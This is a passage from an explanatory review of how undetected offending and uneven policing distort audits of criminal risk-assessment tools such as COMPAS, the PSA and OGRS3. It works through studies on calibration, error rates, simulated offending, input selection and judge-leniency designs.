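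The true share probably lies in between. Each further offence brings another chance of arrest, so hidden reoffenders include many people who offend only occasionally. COMPAS probably gives hidden reoffenders lower scores than the reoffenders whom police catch, 52% of whom it flagged. But if the score predicts reoffending at all, it should flag hidden reoffenders more often than people who did not reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues also think it unlikely that the tool would identify hidden reoffenders more easily than arrested ones. In their simulations, hidden reoffenders always fell on both sides of the cut-off, so the outer limits are probably too pessimistic.

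The data error that Barenstein found makes little difference. Without the 998 people wrongly included, the rearrest rates are 30% for white defendants and 43% for Black defendants. The gap would close if about 269 white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. The possible range for white defendants becomes roughly 7% to 29% for the false positive rate and 34% to 64% for the false negative rate, and the figures for Black defendants are still outside both ranges.

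### Why equal offending would not equalise the error rates

Chouldechova's equation shows that a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates if one group reoffends more. Equal reoffending would make equal error rates possible but would not guarantee them. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, and learning more about what they did later would not change those percentages. Even if the two groups turned out to have reoffended equally, at least one error rate would still differ between them. The disparity is therefore not just a by-product of different rearrest rates, although some people have read the equation that way.

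In any group where a share p reoffends,

share flagged = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

If p is 51% for both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

24 points = 0.51 × (gap in false negative rates) + 0.49 × (gap in false positive rates).

If white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants, the two gaps in error rates would have to average about 24 percentage points, however the reoffenders who escaped arrest were distributed. ProPublica published gaps of 20 and 21 points, so at least one of the true gaps would have to be wider than the published one.

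A tool designed to have similar error rates across races fares better. Fogliato and colleagues trained several models on the Broward data and set each to flag about 30% of defendants. For an ordinary logistic regression, and for COMPAS with a higher cut-off, no arrangement of hidden white reoffenders, up to 20% of white defendants, could make the error rates equal. For two models already adjusted for fairness using rearrest data, the rates could be equal once the hidden share passed 8%. With 12% hidden and a third of those flagged, one of the two had nearly equal rates for both races. Correcting a tool using flawed outcomes can still help, though the result depends on how many of the hidden reoffenders the tool flags.

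### How few hidden reoffenders it takes to upset a calibration test

Researchers usually call a tool calibrated if race does not help to predict rearrest, to a statistically significant degree, once the score is known. COMPAS passed this test in the Broward data. Fogliato and colleagues repeated the test assuming different numbers of hidden white reoffenders. COMPAS failed under some arrangements once the hidden share reached 4% (about 100 people), and under all of them at 7% (about 170 people).

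Both shares are well below the 12% needed to equalise reoffending. The two claims made in defence of COMPAS, that the groups reoffend equally and that its scores are calibrated for reoffending, thus conflict. If the scores are calibrated, and Black defendants have higher scores, then Black defendants must reoffend more.

A second test compares the races at each of the ten score levels and combines the differences in a chi-squared statistic. COMPAS also passed this test comfortably (p = 0.49). But it would fail if there were 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than 1% of white defendants, and all of them had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was already largest. That concentration is unlikely, but when Fogliato and colleagues capped the hidden reoffenders at each level at a tenth of the white defendants rearrested at that level, the number needed rose only to 30: 12 with a score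 of 6, nine with a 7 and nine with an 8.

These are worst cases. Fogliato and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that police catch the same share of reoffenders at every score but a different share in each racial group. To estimate those shares, they assumed that each group includes some people who are certain to reoffend. The highest predicted chance of rearrest in a group then equals the chance that police catch a reoffender in that group. By this method, police missed about 13% of white reoffenders and 7% of Black reoffenders, with large margins of error, and COMPAS still passed. The researchers themselves doubt the assumption. Passing is also weak evidence, because with those figures the same score would mean a 7% higher chance of reoffending for a white defendant than for a Black defendant (0.93 / 0.87), and a sample of this size could easily miss that difference.

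Hidden reoffenders can also make a fair tool look unfair. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that a tool it had built seemed to overestimate the risk posed by white offenders, who were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. Fogliato and colleagues could not obtain the tool, so they built a similar one from the commission's data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. It had the same fault, most clearly at the highest scores. (One passage of their paper says "underestimates", but the data and the rest of the paper show the opposite.)

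The Pennsylvania data included 31,607 white offenders, of whom 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. The tool would pass the chi-squared test if another 1,001 of them, mostly with scores of 6 or higher, had reoffended without being arrested. This would require police to have missed only 6.9% of white reoffenders (1,001 of 14,553) and no Black ones. If more than 13% of all white offenders were hidden reoffenders, the tool might instead be underestimating white offenders' risk.

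The obvious way to correct the gap would be to lower white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders'. If the gap came from a difference in arrests, this would add a racial bias to a tool that had none. A 6.9% difference in arrest probability is small compared with the differences researchers have measured for many offences. This shows only that uneven arrests could explain the gap, and the same data are equally consistent with a real difference in reoffending.

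### Ranking accuracy

Northpointe also defended COMPAS by showing that it ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, with ties counted as half. A score that ranks at random has an AUC of 0.5. Fogliato and colleagues put the AUC of COMPAS for rearrest at about 0.69 for both races. (ProPublica's figure of about 62% comes from a different method, which also used the time until rearrest.)

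If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested, the true AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, it could range from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84, which is very good.

The range is wide because the AUC compares every reoffender with every non-reoffender, so reclassifying one person changes many comparisons. Both limits are unrealistic extremes. The lower limit assumes that all 296 hidden reoffenders had the lowest scores among people with no new arrest, so nearly a quarter of all reoffenders would rank below almost everyone else. The upper limit assumes they had the highest scores, so they would rank above nearly every non-reoffender.

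A single assumption replaces the range with one number. If police were equally likely to catch every white reoffender, whatever their score, then

recorded AUC = (1 − r) × true AUC + r / 2,

where r is the share of people with no new arrest who are hidden reoffenders. Here r is 296 out of 1,488, or 20%, which gives a true AUC of about 0.74. Hidden reoffenders scattered in this way make a tool look worse than it is, because the audit treats some of its correct warnings as mistakes. COMPAS would then rank white defendants more accurately than Black defendants, and the equality Northpointe reported would be an accident of the arrest data.

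### Wrongful arrests and missed offenders in both groups

The analysis so far assumes that everyone with a new arrest committed a crime. Correcting for a wrongful arrest moves a person from the row of reoffenders to the row of non-reoffenders, the opposite of correcting for an undetected crime. Suppose that 5% of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, or 95 people, had committed no crime. If COMPAS had flagged them as often as the others with a new arrest, the corrected false positive rate for Black defendants would be 46%, up from the recorded 45%. If it had flagged all 95, the rate would be 48%. The effect is small unless wrongful arrests are much more common than this, but it widens the racial gap if they fall mainly on Black defendants.

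The other assumption, that police miss only white reoffenders, is plainly false. Fogliato and colleagues adopted it to simplify the presentation, and they point out that the limits for each group depend only on that group's own numbers, so an analyst can calculate them separately. If 12% of Black defendants were hidden reoffenders too, their false positive rate would lie between 27% and 60%, and their false negative rate between 23% and 42%. Each range would slightly overlap the one for white defendants. But the false positive rates would be equal only if nearly all hidden white reoffenders had low scores and nearly all hidden Black reoffenders had high ones, and the gap in false negative rates would then be very large.

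It matters more which group's offenders police miss more often. The evidence on marijuana suggests that they miss white offenders more often. But in 2021, Fogliato and colleagues found in police reports of violent crime that arrest rates for assault and robbery were lower when the offender was Black. The table below shows how each pattern would change the Broward figures, assuming that police catch the same share of a group's reoffenders at every score. Under that assumption, the false negative rates stay at 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants.

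| Reoffenders whom police arrest | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | Predictive value, white | Predictive value, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (as in the records) | 23% | 45% | 59% | 63% |
| 80% of white, 90% of Black | 18% | 41% | 74% | 70% |
| 90% of white, 80% of Black | 21% | 35% | 66% | 79% |

If police miss more white reoffenders, the gap in false positive rates grows slightly, from 21 points to 23, and a flag becomes more reliable for white defendants. If they miss more Black reoffenders, the gap falls to 14 points. A flagged Black defendant would then be considerably more likely to reoffend than a flagged white defendant, so COMPAS would understate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. The gap in false positive rates would disappear if police caught every white reoffender but only 71% of Black reoffenders.

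Nobody knows which row best matches Broward County. Florida is not among the 16 states in the 2021 study, and ProPublica's outcome combines violent, property and drug arrests, which may be biased in different directions.

### Does a fairer model cost public safety?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that COMPAS can be made fairer without becoming less accurate. They hold that adjusting the tool for fairness has no downside for the public as long as the adjustment is no larger than the racial bias in arrests.

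To estimate that bias, they used 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's files and compared Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. They made the comparison by weighting, by matching, and with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups of similar people and compares outcomes within them. They report that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher. Their appendix shows that the variable they analysed was the COMPAS score, although later in the article they describe the figure as a gap in recidivism rates and treat it as a sign of bias in arrests. The estimate therefore describes the tool's predictions and doesn't measure how far rearrest differs from reoffending.

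The people compared were probably not similar, either. COMPAS does not take race as an input, so two people with identical inputs get the same score. Any remaining gap must come from inputs that the comparison left out or measured too roughly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their table of variables lists sex, year of birth, marital status and legal status, with no count of earlier arrests. Most people also appear at least three times in the 60,789 observations, because a third of the observations are scores for reoffending, a third for violence and a third for missing court.

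They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS had given a person a high or low score. The ratio between the groups' rates, where 1 means equal treatment, fell from 0.48 in the COMPAS scores to 0.38 in the model's predictions. They conclude that such models amplify the bias in their "training dataset". However, ProPublica's file contains COMPAS's output for one county, and Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to build the tool are not public.

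The amplification comes from picking the likelier label for each person. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, a model that uses only group membership will label everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second. This is a good reason to use predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, but it is irrelevant to whether arrests are biased.

The main experiment concerned demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared an ordinary model with the one that came closest to parity, and checked both against new arrests in a corrected version of ProPublica's two-year file. Their tables count a person with no new arrest as a "positive", the reverse of the usual convention. In ordinary terms, the results were:

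| | Ordinary model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged, of 621 | 218 | 14 |
| Others flagged, of 623 | 82 | 9 |
| Black people with a new arrest but rated low risk, of 262 | 107 | 250 |
| Others with a new arrest but rated low risk, of 179 | 124 | 171 |
| Black people with no new arrest but flagged, of 359 | 63 | 2 |
| Others with no new arrest but flagged, of 444 | 27 | 1 |

The parity model treats the groups alike by flagging almost nobody. It wrongly flags only three people but misses 95% of those who were rearrested.

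Unless the arrests were wrongful, these misses are real errors, because the people arrested did commit new crimes. Counting people who reoffended without being arrested would only add to the number the model missed. A fairness constraint could leave the true number of misses unchanged if it moved flags from Black defendants to white defendants who reoffend without being caught, but this model flagged fewer people in both groups.

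Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue more convincingly that many of these arrests are for minor offences. A judge deciding on release mostly wants to know about the danger of violence, and failing to predict an arrest for drug possession may do the public little harm. Their second experiment also supports their case better. It used equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, and the adjusted model flagged about half as many people as the ordinary one. It was right about rearrest for 74% of Black people, compared with 75% for the ordinary model, and both models were right for 78% of others. The adjusted model missed 110 more people who were rearrested but made 102 fewer wrong flags. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the new offences were, which these tables do not record.

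### What a gap in rearrest can show

Suppose a better study found that, among people who were alike in age, record and current charge, 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants had a new arrest. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

rearrest rate = reoffence rate × share of reoffenders whom police arrest.

The gap in rearrest rates could come entirely from policing, if half of each group reoffended and police caught 80% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones. It could also come entirely from reoffending, if police caught 80% of reoffenders in both groups, and 50% of Black defendants and 37.5% of white defendants reoffended. In both cases, the records would show that 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants were rearrested. Matching people on more characteristics makes them more alike on the day of release, but it does not reveal how closely police watch them afterwards.

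Equal rearrest rates do not rule out label bias. If 30% of each group had a new arrest, and police arrested 80% of Black reoffenders but only 60% of white ones, then 37.5% of Black defendants and 50% of white defendants reoffended. A tool calibrated to those arrests would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', and tests using only the same records could not reveal the bias.

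Separating the explanations requires outside evidence on the chance of arrest, and the answer varies by offence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. A racial gap in drug rearrests is therefore weak evidence of a gap in drug offending. For violent crime, the national comparison of victims' descriptions with arrests found a much smaller difference, so a gap in violent rearrests is harder to explain by policing alone.

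Even a reliable figure for each offence can't be used directly to correct for each person. Suppose police have a 6.5% chance of making an arrest for an offence by a Black person and a 5% chance for the same offence by a white person, a ratio of 1.3. Among people who commit one offence, Black reoffenders are 1.3 times as likely to have a new arrest. Among people who commit fifty offences, 97% of Black reoffenders and 92% of white reoffenders have at least one new arrest, a ratio of 1.05. The same difference in policing therefore distorts the records of occasional offenders much more than those of frequent ones, so an auditor who applied a single correction to every score would be wrong about both kinds of offender.

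## How past arrests used as inputs hide a gap in scores

The chance of arrest affects both a risk tool's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Most tools give a higher score to someone with a criminal record, and that record depends on both how often the person offended and how often police caught them.

Suppose Adam and Ben each commit ten drug offences. Each offence has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest where Adam lives and a 20% chance where Ben lives. On average, a man in Adam's position will have one prior arrest and a man in Ben's position will have two. A tool that adds points for each prior arrest will score Ben higher, although both men committed the same number of drug offences.

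An auditor who compares the scores of people with the same arrest record will compare Ben with someone like Carl, rather than with Adam. Carl lives near Adam and also has two arrests, but he has probably committed closer to twenty offences. Ben and Carl get the same score, so the tool passes the audit, even though Carl has offended about twice as often.

Some tools include whether a person has a record but not how long it is. Policing still affects these tools, because after ten offences 65% of people in Adam's position and 89% of people in Ben's have at least one arrest.

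*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes this kind of audit as common. Many rearrest tools have a reputation for objectivity because they give the same prediction for two people with the same age, gender and arrest record.

### Four tools and 10,000 people

In 2023 Zilka and colleagues made what they believe was the first attempt to measure how much such audits miss. They assembled individual criminal histories from Harris County, Texas, court records for 1992 to 2012, which identify each person. They then calculated the scores that four tools would have given a random sample of 10,000 adults. They left out COMPAS because its formula is not public.

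Two of the scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool. One estimates the risk of any new arrest, and the other estimates the risk of an arrest for a violent offense. The third score comes from a version of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) that Virginia has since updated, and the fourth comes from the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3 (OGRS3).

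None of these tools uses race, and most of their inputs are convictions and pending charges, not arrests alone. The PSA, for example, scores the risk of any new arrest from 1 to 6. A 30-year-old with no record gets no points and a score of 1. A pending charge from an earlier case would add three points and raise the score to 3. If that case had instead ended in a conviction for a minor offence and a jail sentence, it would also add three points. One extra arrest can therefore raise the score by two levels, even before any conviction.

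Zilka and colleagues first compared people as an ordinary audit would. They matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band (18 to 29, or 30 and over) who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. When all scores were converted to a 100-point range, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than their white matches, depending on the tool. Because race is not an input, these gaps must come from details the matching ignored, such as a person's exact age or whether an arrest led to a conviction.

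### Simulating the offences that led to no arrest

The next step was to estimate how many offences the records left out. For each type of offence, and each group of people of the same race, sex and age band, Zilka and colleagues took an arrest rate from the national surveys of drug use and crime victims. They then calculated

offences = arrests / arrest rate

unrecorded offences = λ × offences − arrests.

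Here λ is the share of the group's offences committed by people with an arrest record. People without a record committed the rest, and they are not in the sample.

If a group has 100 drug arrests and an arrest rate of 5%, it committed 2,000 drug offences. When λ is 1, people with a record committed all 2,000, which leaves 1,900 unrecorded offences to divide among them. When λ is 0.5, they committed 1,000, which leaves 900. A group with the same number of arrests but an arrest rate of 10% committed 1,000 offences, so it also has 900 to divide when λ is 1.

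A computer then assigned each unrecorded offence to someone in the group by a weighted lottery. A person's weight was

unrecorded offences per person in the group + ω × the person's own arrests for that type of offence.

The number ω controls how much past arrests raise a person's chance of being assigned unrecorded offences, and Zilka and colleagues know of no public data from which to estimate it. If 1,900 drug offences are shared among a group of 100 people, the average is 19 each. With ω at 1, someone with no drug arrests has a weight of 19 and someone with five has a weight of 24, so the lottery spreads the offences almost evenly. With ω at 10, the weights are 19 and 69. For their main results, Zilka and colleagues set ω to 1 and counted only arrests within a rolling ten-year window, so that a single arrest at 18 would not affect how many offences a person is assigned at 40.

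Finally, Zilka and colleagues matched people again, this time on recorded and simulated offences together. Everyone's score stayed the same because the tools use only the official record. The second comparison paired different people, as if an auditor had compared Ben with Adam instead of with Carl.

| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on simulated offending |
|---|---|---|
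| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| VPRAI | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

On the PSA's original scale, 7.1 points is a little over a third of a level. A gap of this size would appear if about one in three Black people scored one level higher than their white matches and the rest scored the same.

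Drug offences and drunk driving probably account for much of the increase. In *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, a 2022 poster on an early version of the work, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues estimated that police arrested Black men over 30 for these offences about two and a half times as often as white men of that age. Drug enforcement affects the PSA's violence score less, but it still has some effect because a pending charge or earlier conviction of any kind adds a point. Matching on simulated offending also widened the gap more among men than among women. In the PSA's score for any new arrest, the gap grew by 7 to 8 points for men and 2 to 4 points for women.

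The score gaps between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people were small, and for most tools they varied considerably with λ and ω. Hispanic people scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when matched on arrests, and 0.2 to 0.9 points higher when matched on simulated offending. The victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to give reliable arrest rates, so Zilka and colleagues used white people's arrest rates for violent and property crime instead. Hispanic ethnicity in the Harris County database was also guessed from surnames. This evidence is too weak to show that the tools treat Hispanic people fairly.

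The poster also compared the estimated offending of Black and white people with the same PSA score. At low scores, Black people had committed fewer estimated offences on average than white people. At high scores, the results were mixed and depended heavily on ω, which ranged from 1 to 100. The evidence that equal scores hide unequal offending is therefore stronger for people with low scores than for people with high scores, whom courts are most likely to detain.

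### How reliable the larger gap is

The arrest rates are national averages, but the people all came from Harris County. Marijuana enforcement and assault arrests both differ greatly between places, so the true gap there could be wider or narrower than the estimate. The drug survey's arrest rates are also per person, not per offence, so if someone committed fifty offences and was arrested once, dividing arrests by the rate would miss most of the other forty-nine.

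The table also depends on setting λ at 1, which means that people without an arrest record committed none of the estimated offences. In fact, many people who offend never get an arrest record, so Zilka and colleagues repeated the analysis with λ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and with ω at up to 10. The gap between Black and white people depended more on the tool than on λ or ω.

They also estimated λ separately for each group, which made the gaps slightly smaller. The estimates were generally higher for Black people. For drunk driving among men over 34, for example, λ was 0.51 for Black men and 0.38 for white men. A higher λ assigns more unrecorded offences to the Black people in the sample, who are then matched with white people who have longer records and higher scores.

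However, these estimates do not measure what the formula needs. For drug offences and drunk driving, Zilka and colleagues calculated the share of people with an arrest record who admitted the offence in the past year. Suppose a group has 1,000 drug users, 200 of whom have an arrest record, and 300 non-users who also have one. The calculation would give 40% (200 out of 500), but if all users offend equally often, people with a record commit only 20% of the drug offences (200 out of 1,000). For violent and property crime, Zilka and colleagues used the share of people with at least two arrests for the same offence, which also depends on policing. The smaller gaps are therefore not clearly more accurate than the ones in the table.

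Another test multiplied Black people's arrest rates by two, three and five. For the PSA's score for any new arrest, doubling the rates raised the gap from 7.1 to 8.5 points, and multiplying them by five raised it to 14.2. Zilka and colleagues tested only larger differences in policing, because smaller ones would not increase the harm. A run with equal arrest rates for both races would have been more useful, since any increase in the gap would then have come from the simulation method. Doubling the Black arrest rates added only 1.4 points, whereas switching from arrests to simulated offending had added 6, so the method may have contributed a good deal. The assault figures from Memphis and Detroit also suggest that smaller and even reversed differences are realistic for some offences.

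The published margins of error for the gaps in the table are all below half a point, but they reflect only variation across five runs of the analysis. They leave out the much greater uncertainty about arrest rates, λ and ω. The study gives good reason to distrust an audit that matches people only on arrests, especially where drug enforcement is uneven. Its figures of 4.5 to 10.7 points are a rough guide to how large the hidden gap might be.

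Some also argue that the gap is not a fault. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Sam Corbett-Davies and others, who attribute the racial disparities in COMPAS partly to Black defendants' greater number of prior arrests, which they regard as a strong sign of future offending. Prior arrests very probably carry some information about reoffending, but tests that use rearrest as the outcome overstate how much. Even if everybody offended equally often, people in heavily policed areas would have more arrests both in the past and in the future, so past arrests would still predict rearrest.

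### Less informative records

Heavy policing can also make a record less useful for telling people apart. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) shows how this happens in a tool that counts markers such as earlier arrests, convictions and pending charges, and flags anyone who has enough of them.

In Pollanen's example, the tool counts ten markers. In each of two groups, 3% of people go on to commit a violent offence, and the tool flags 62% of them. The groups differ only in the records of everyone else. Each marker appears in the records of 15% of non-violent people in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed group.

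| | Lightly policed group | Heavily policed group |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 11% |

Each marker is only a little over twice as common in the heavily policed group, but the false positive rate is thirteen times as high because a few extra markers push many more people past the cut-off. Pollanen proves that the best predictive value such a tool can reach is no higher for the heavily policed group, whatever the cut-off. Rescaling the scores does not help either, because it leaves everyone in the same order.

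The size of the effect depends on the assumption that extra policing lengthens only the records of people who will not reoffend. In practice, police also catch more of those who will. When Pollanen made each marker about a tenth more common among future violent offenders in the heavily policed group, the predictive value was still about five times as high in the lightly policed group as in the heavily policed one, down from six times. If police doubled everyone's probability of arrest, the records of future violent offenders could grow by more than a tenth, and the effect would then be smaller.

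Pollanen checked the theory against ProPublica's COMPAS data from 2013 and 2014. On average, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the theory, but a real difference in past offending could produce the same pattern. Pollanen does not present the pattern as evidence that policing was the cause.

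### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers often add inputs to improve a tool's predictions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can backfire when the tool learns from rearrests. Their main example of such an input is the neighbourhood where a person lives.

Ben and Carl have the same arrest record, but Ben lives where police make more arrests. Ben has therefore probably committed fewer offences, and if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he is less likely to offend again. But each new offence is more likely to lead to an arrest for Ben than for Carl. In the model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use, someone in Ben's position is more likely to be rearrested overall. A tool trained on rearrests would therefore raise his score because of his address, even though his address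 suggests that he is less likely to offend again.

To find out when an input does harm, they compare the tool's average squared error in predicting true reoffending with and without that input. Among people who are alike on all the other inputs, let V be the average variance that the new input adds to the predictions. Let C be the average covariance between those predictions and true reoffending, which is positive if the people whose predictions rise are the ones who reoffend more. Then

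change in average squared error = V − 2C.

If every reoffence led to an arrest and nobody else was arrested, C would equal V, and adding the input would reduce the error by V. This is the usual argument for giving a tool all the available data. With label bias, C can be smaller than V or even negative, and the input makes predictions worse whenever C is less than half of V. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for models in which the prediction rises or falls in a straight line with the input. A developer should leave out an input if it is positively correlated with rearrest but negatively correlated with reoffending, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike.

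Suppose that half of the people with a certain age and record live in a heavily policed area, and that police rearrest 40% of them and 20% of the others. The tool predicts 30% for everyone if it doesn't use the address, and 40% and 20% if it does. If 48% of people in the heavily policed area and 52% of the others actually reoffend, using the address moves the predictions in the wrong direction and increases the error.

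Using the address also increases the error if the true figures are 52% in the heavily policed area and 48% elsewhere. The predictions then differ in the right direction, but by 20 points instead of 4. Using the address reduces the error only if the true difference is more than half the difference in rearrest, which here means more than 10 points.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of prior arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no data on true reoffending, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district ranked people better when those arrested in heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record,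 while the model with the district did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The test confirms that the choice of inputs depends on how the district relates to reoffending, but it cannot show which assumption holds in that county.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' evidence from health care is stronger because it includes a measure of the true outcome. Hospitals in the United States use a tool to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The tool predicts future medical costs as a stand-in for illness, although Black patients tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients. The researchers used a synthetic version of the patient data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least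 three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

The rule does not imply that developers should drop arrest history, since prior arrests are probably positively correlated with both rearrest and reoffending. Leaving out the neighbourhood would not remove the gap between Adam and Ben, because a model that uses only age and prior arrests would still give Ben the higher score. Adding information from outside the arrest record can make matters worse. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* warns that if a tool uses police intelligence as well as arrests, as one prison tool does, biased intelligence would compound the bias in the arrest data.

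### Using the neighbourhood to interpret the record

Another option is to keep the neighbourhood as an input but use it to interpret the arrest record. Someone who knew the local arrest probabilities could divide Adam's one arrest by 10% and Ben's two arrests by 20%, giving an estimate of ten offences for each man.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) develops a statistical version of this idea in reply to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. The model treats true offending as an unknown that, together with the level of policing, affects arrests. In tests on data simulated with the equations Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had used, it predicted offending better than ordinary models with or without neighbourhood as an input, and its errors were unrelated to how heavily police patrolled an area.

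This success depended on information a real developer would not have. Mikhaeil and colleagues gave the model nearly correct values for how strongly arrests follow offending and how offending varies with policing. A wrong value for either made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong value for the second also brought back errors that varied by neighbourhood. They doubt that anyone could supply these values reliably for crime. Their real example is diabetes, where blood tests have shown that about 29% of uninsured Americans with the disease are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with it. A model that used these figures to correct for missed diagnoses predicted the disease well, but criminologists have no equivalent test for undetected offending.

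Correcting for race in the same way would also raise a legal problem in the United States. If police are twice as likely to arrest Black people as white people for a drug offence, the correction would count a Black defendant's drug arrest as half as many offences as a white defendant's. Two people with identical records would then get different scores because of their race, which could violate the constitutional right to equal protection. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and do not claim to resolve it.

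## Ways to estimate what the records leave out

Reweighting corrects for selection only if the records contain whatever guided the decision, and judges and police officers often act on things nobody wrote down. Some researchers therefore compare judges or officers who deal with similar people but make different decisions. Others use data from drivers' phones instead of police reports to measure offences. When neither is possible, an analyst can work out the range of answers consistent with the data.

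### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

If a tool flags a defendant and the judge detains them, nobody finds out whether the flag was right, because police cannot rearrest someone already in jail. An auditor can therefore calculate the tool's error rates only for defendants whom judges released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) described this problem in bail decisions, where the researchers wanted to know whether algorithms predict better than judges. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the same five researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and found that an algorithm could both predict misconduct more accurately than judges and reduce racial disparities.

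*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits these two papers with starting the discussion. It also argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail here, even if judges used only recorded facts. Reweighting, for instance, fails if every judge detains people with a certain record, because there are no released people with that record to give more weight. The paper proposes using the judges' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes when there is reason to think they agree because of their expertise. This is hard to establish for bail, since judges can also agree because they share a prejudice.

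### Learning from lenient judges

Many courthouses assign cases to judges in rotation, so which judge a defendant gets is largely luck. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release far more of them than others. The most lenient judges' cases come closest to showing what would happen if everyone were free before trial.

A hypothetical courthouse randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of three judges, and a tool flags 300 of each judge's defendants. Misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date before trial. The percentages are shares of the people each judge released.

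| | Strict judge | Middle judge | Lenient judge | Estimate for releasing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 500 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Misconduct | 100 (20%) | 175 (25%) | 270 (30%) | 325 (32.5%) |
| Misconduct and flagged | 30 (6%) | 70 (10%) | 126 (14%) | 160 (16%) |
| No misconduct but flagged | 45 (9%) | 77 (11%) | 117 (13%) | 140 (14%) |

The strict judge releases only the safest-looking half of defendants, so few of those released get into trouble. Each rise of 20 points in the release rate adds 5 points to the misconduct rate. Extending this trend from a 90% release rate to 100% gives the 32.5% in the last column. The other two rows work the same way.

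The estimated false positive rate for all defendants is 21% (140 out of 675). An audit of released defendants alone would have found a rate of 15% (239 out of 1,555). It would also have found a false negative rate of 59%, compared with an estimated 51% for all defendants. The judges detained many of the people the tool flagged, so the released group contains too few flags, both correct and incorrect.

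The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges at random. It also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. This second assumption could fail if, for example, strict judges set higher bail and the money at stake makes defendants more careful to attend court. The method does not require judges to agree about who is dangerous.

The last assumption is that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. The possible error is limited because that judge detained only 100 of 1,000 defendants. If all 1,000 had been released, between 270 and 370 would have committed misconduct, whatever the shape of the trend. The strict judge's records alone would give a range of 100 to 600.

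### A New York audit

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied this method to 595,186 New York City cases heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They compared the 268 judges who heard these cases within the same courtroom and period. Judges released 77% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. Among those released, the misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants. By extending the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, they estimated misconduct rates of 43.6% for Black defendants and 34.6% for white defendants, a gap of 9 points.

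The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants, without using race as an input, and set it to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the same share that judges released. The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Part of that gap reflects the difference in misconduct rates, but among defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, the release rate was still 7.9 points higher for white defendants. A simpler scoring method, modelled on a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

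Most of the 7.9 points comes from the mistaken release of white defendants. The published estimates imply that the model would have released 65% of the white defendants who would go on to commit misconduct, but only 49% of such Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, it would have wrongly recommended detention for about 15% of white defendants and 17% of Black defendants. An audit that looked only at false positives, the measure ProPublica is best known for using, would have found little disparity.

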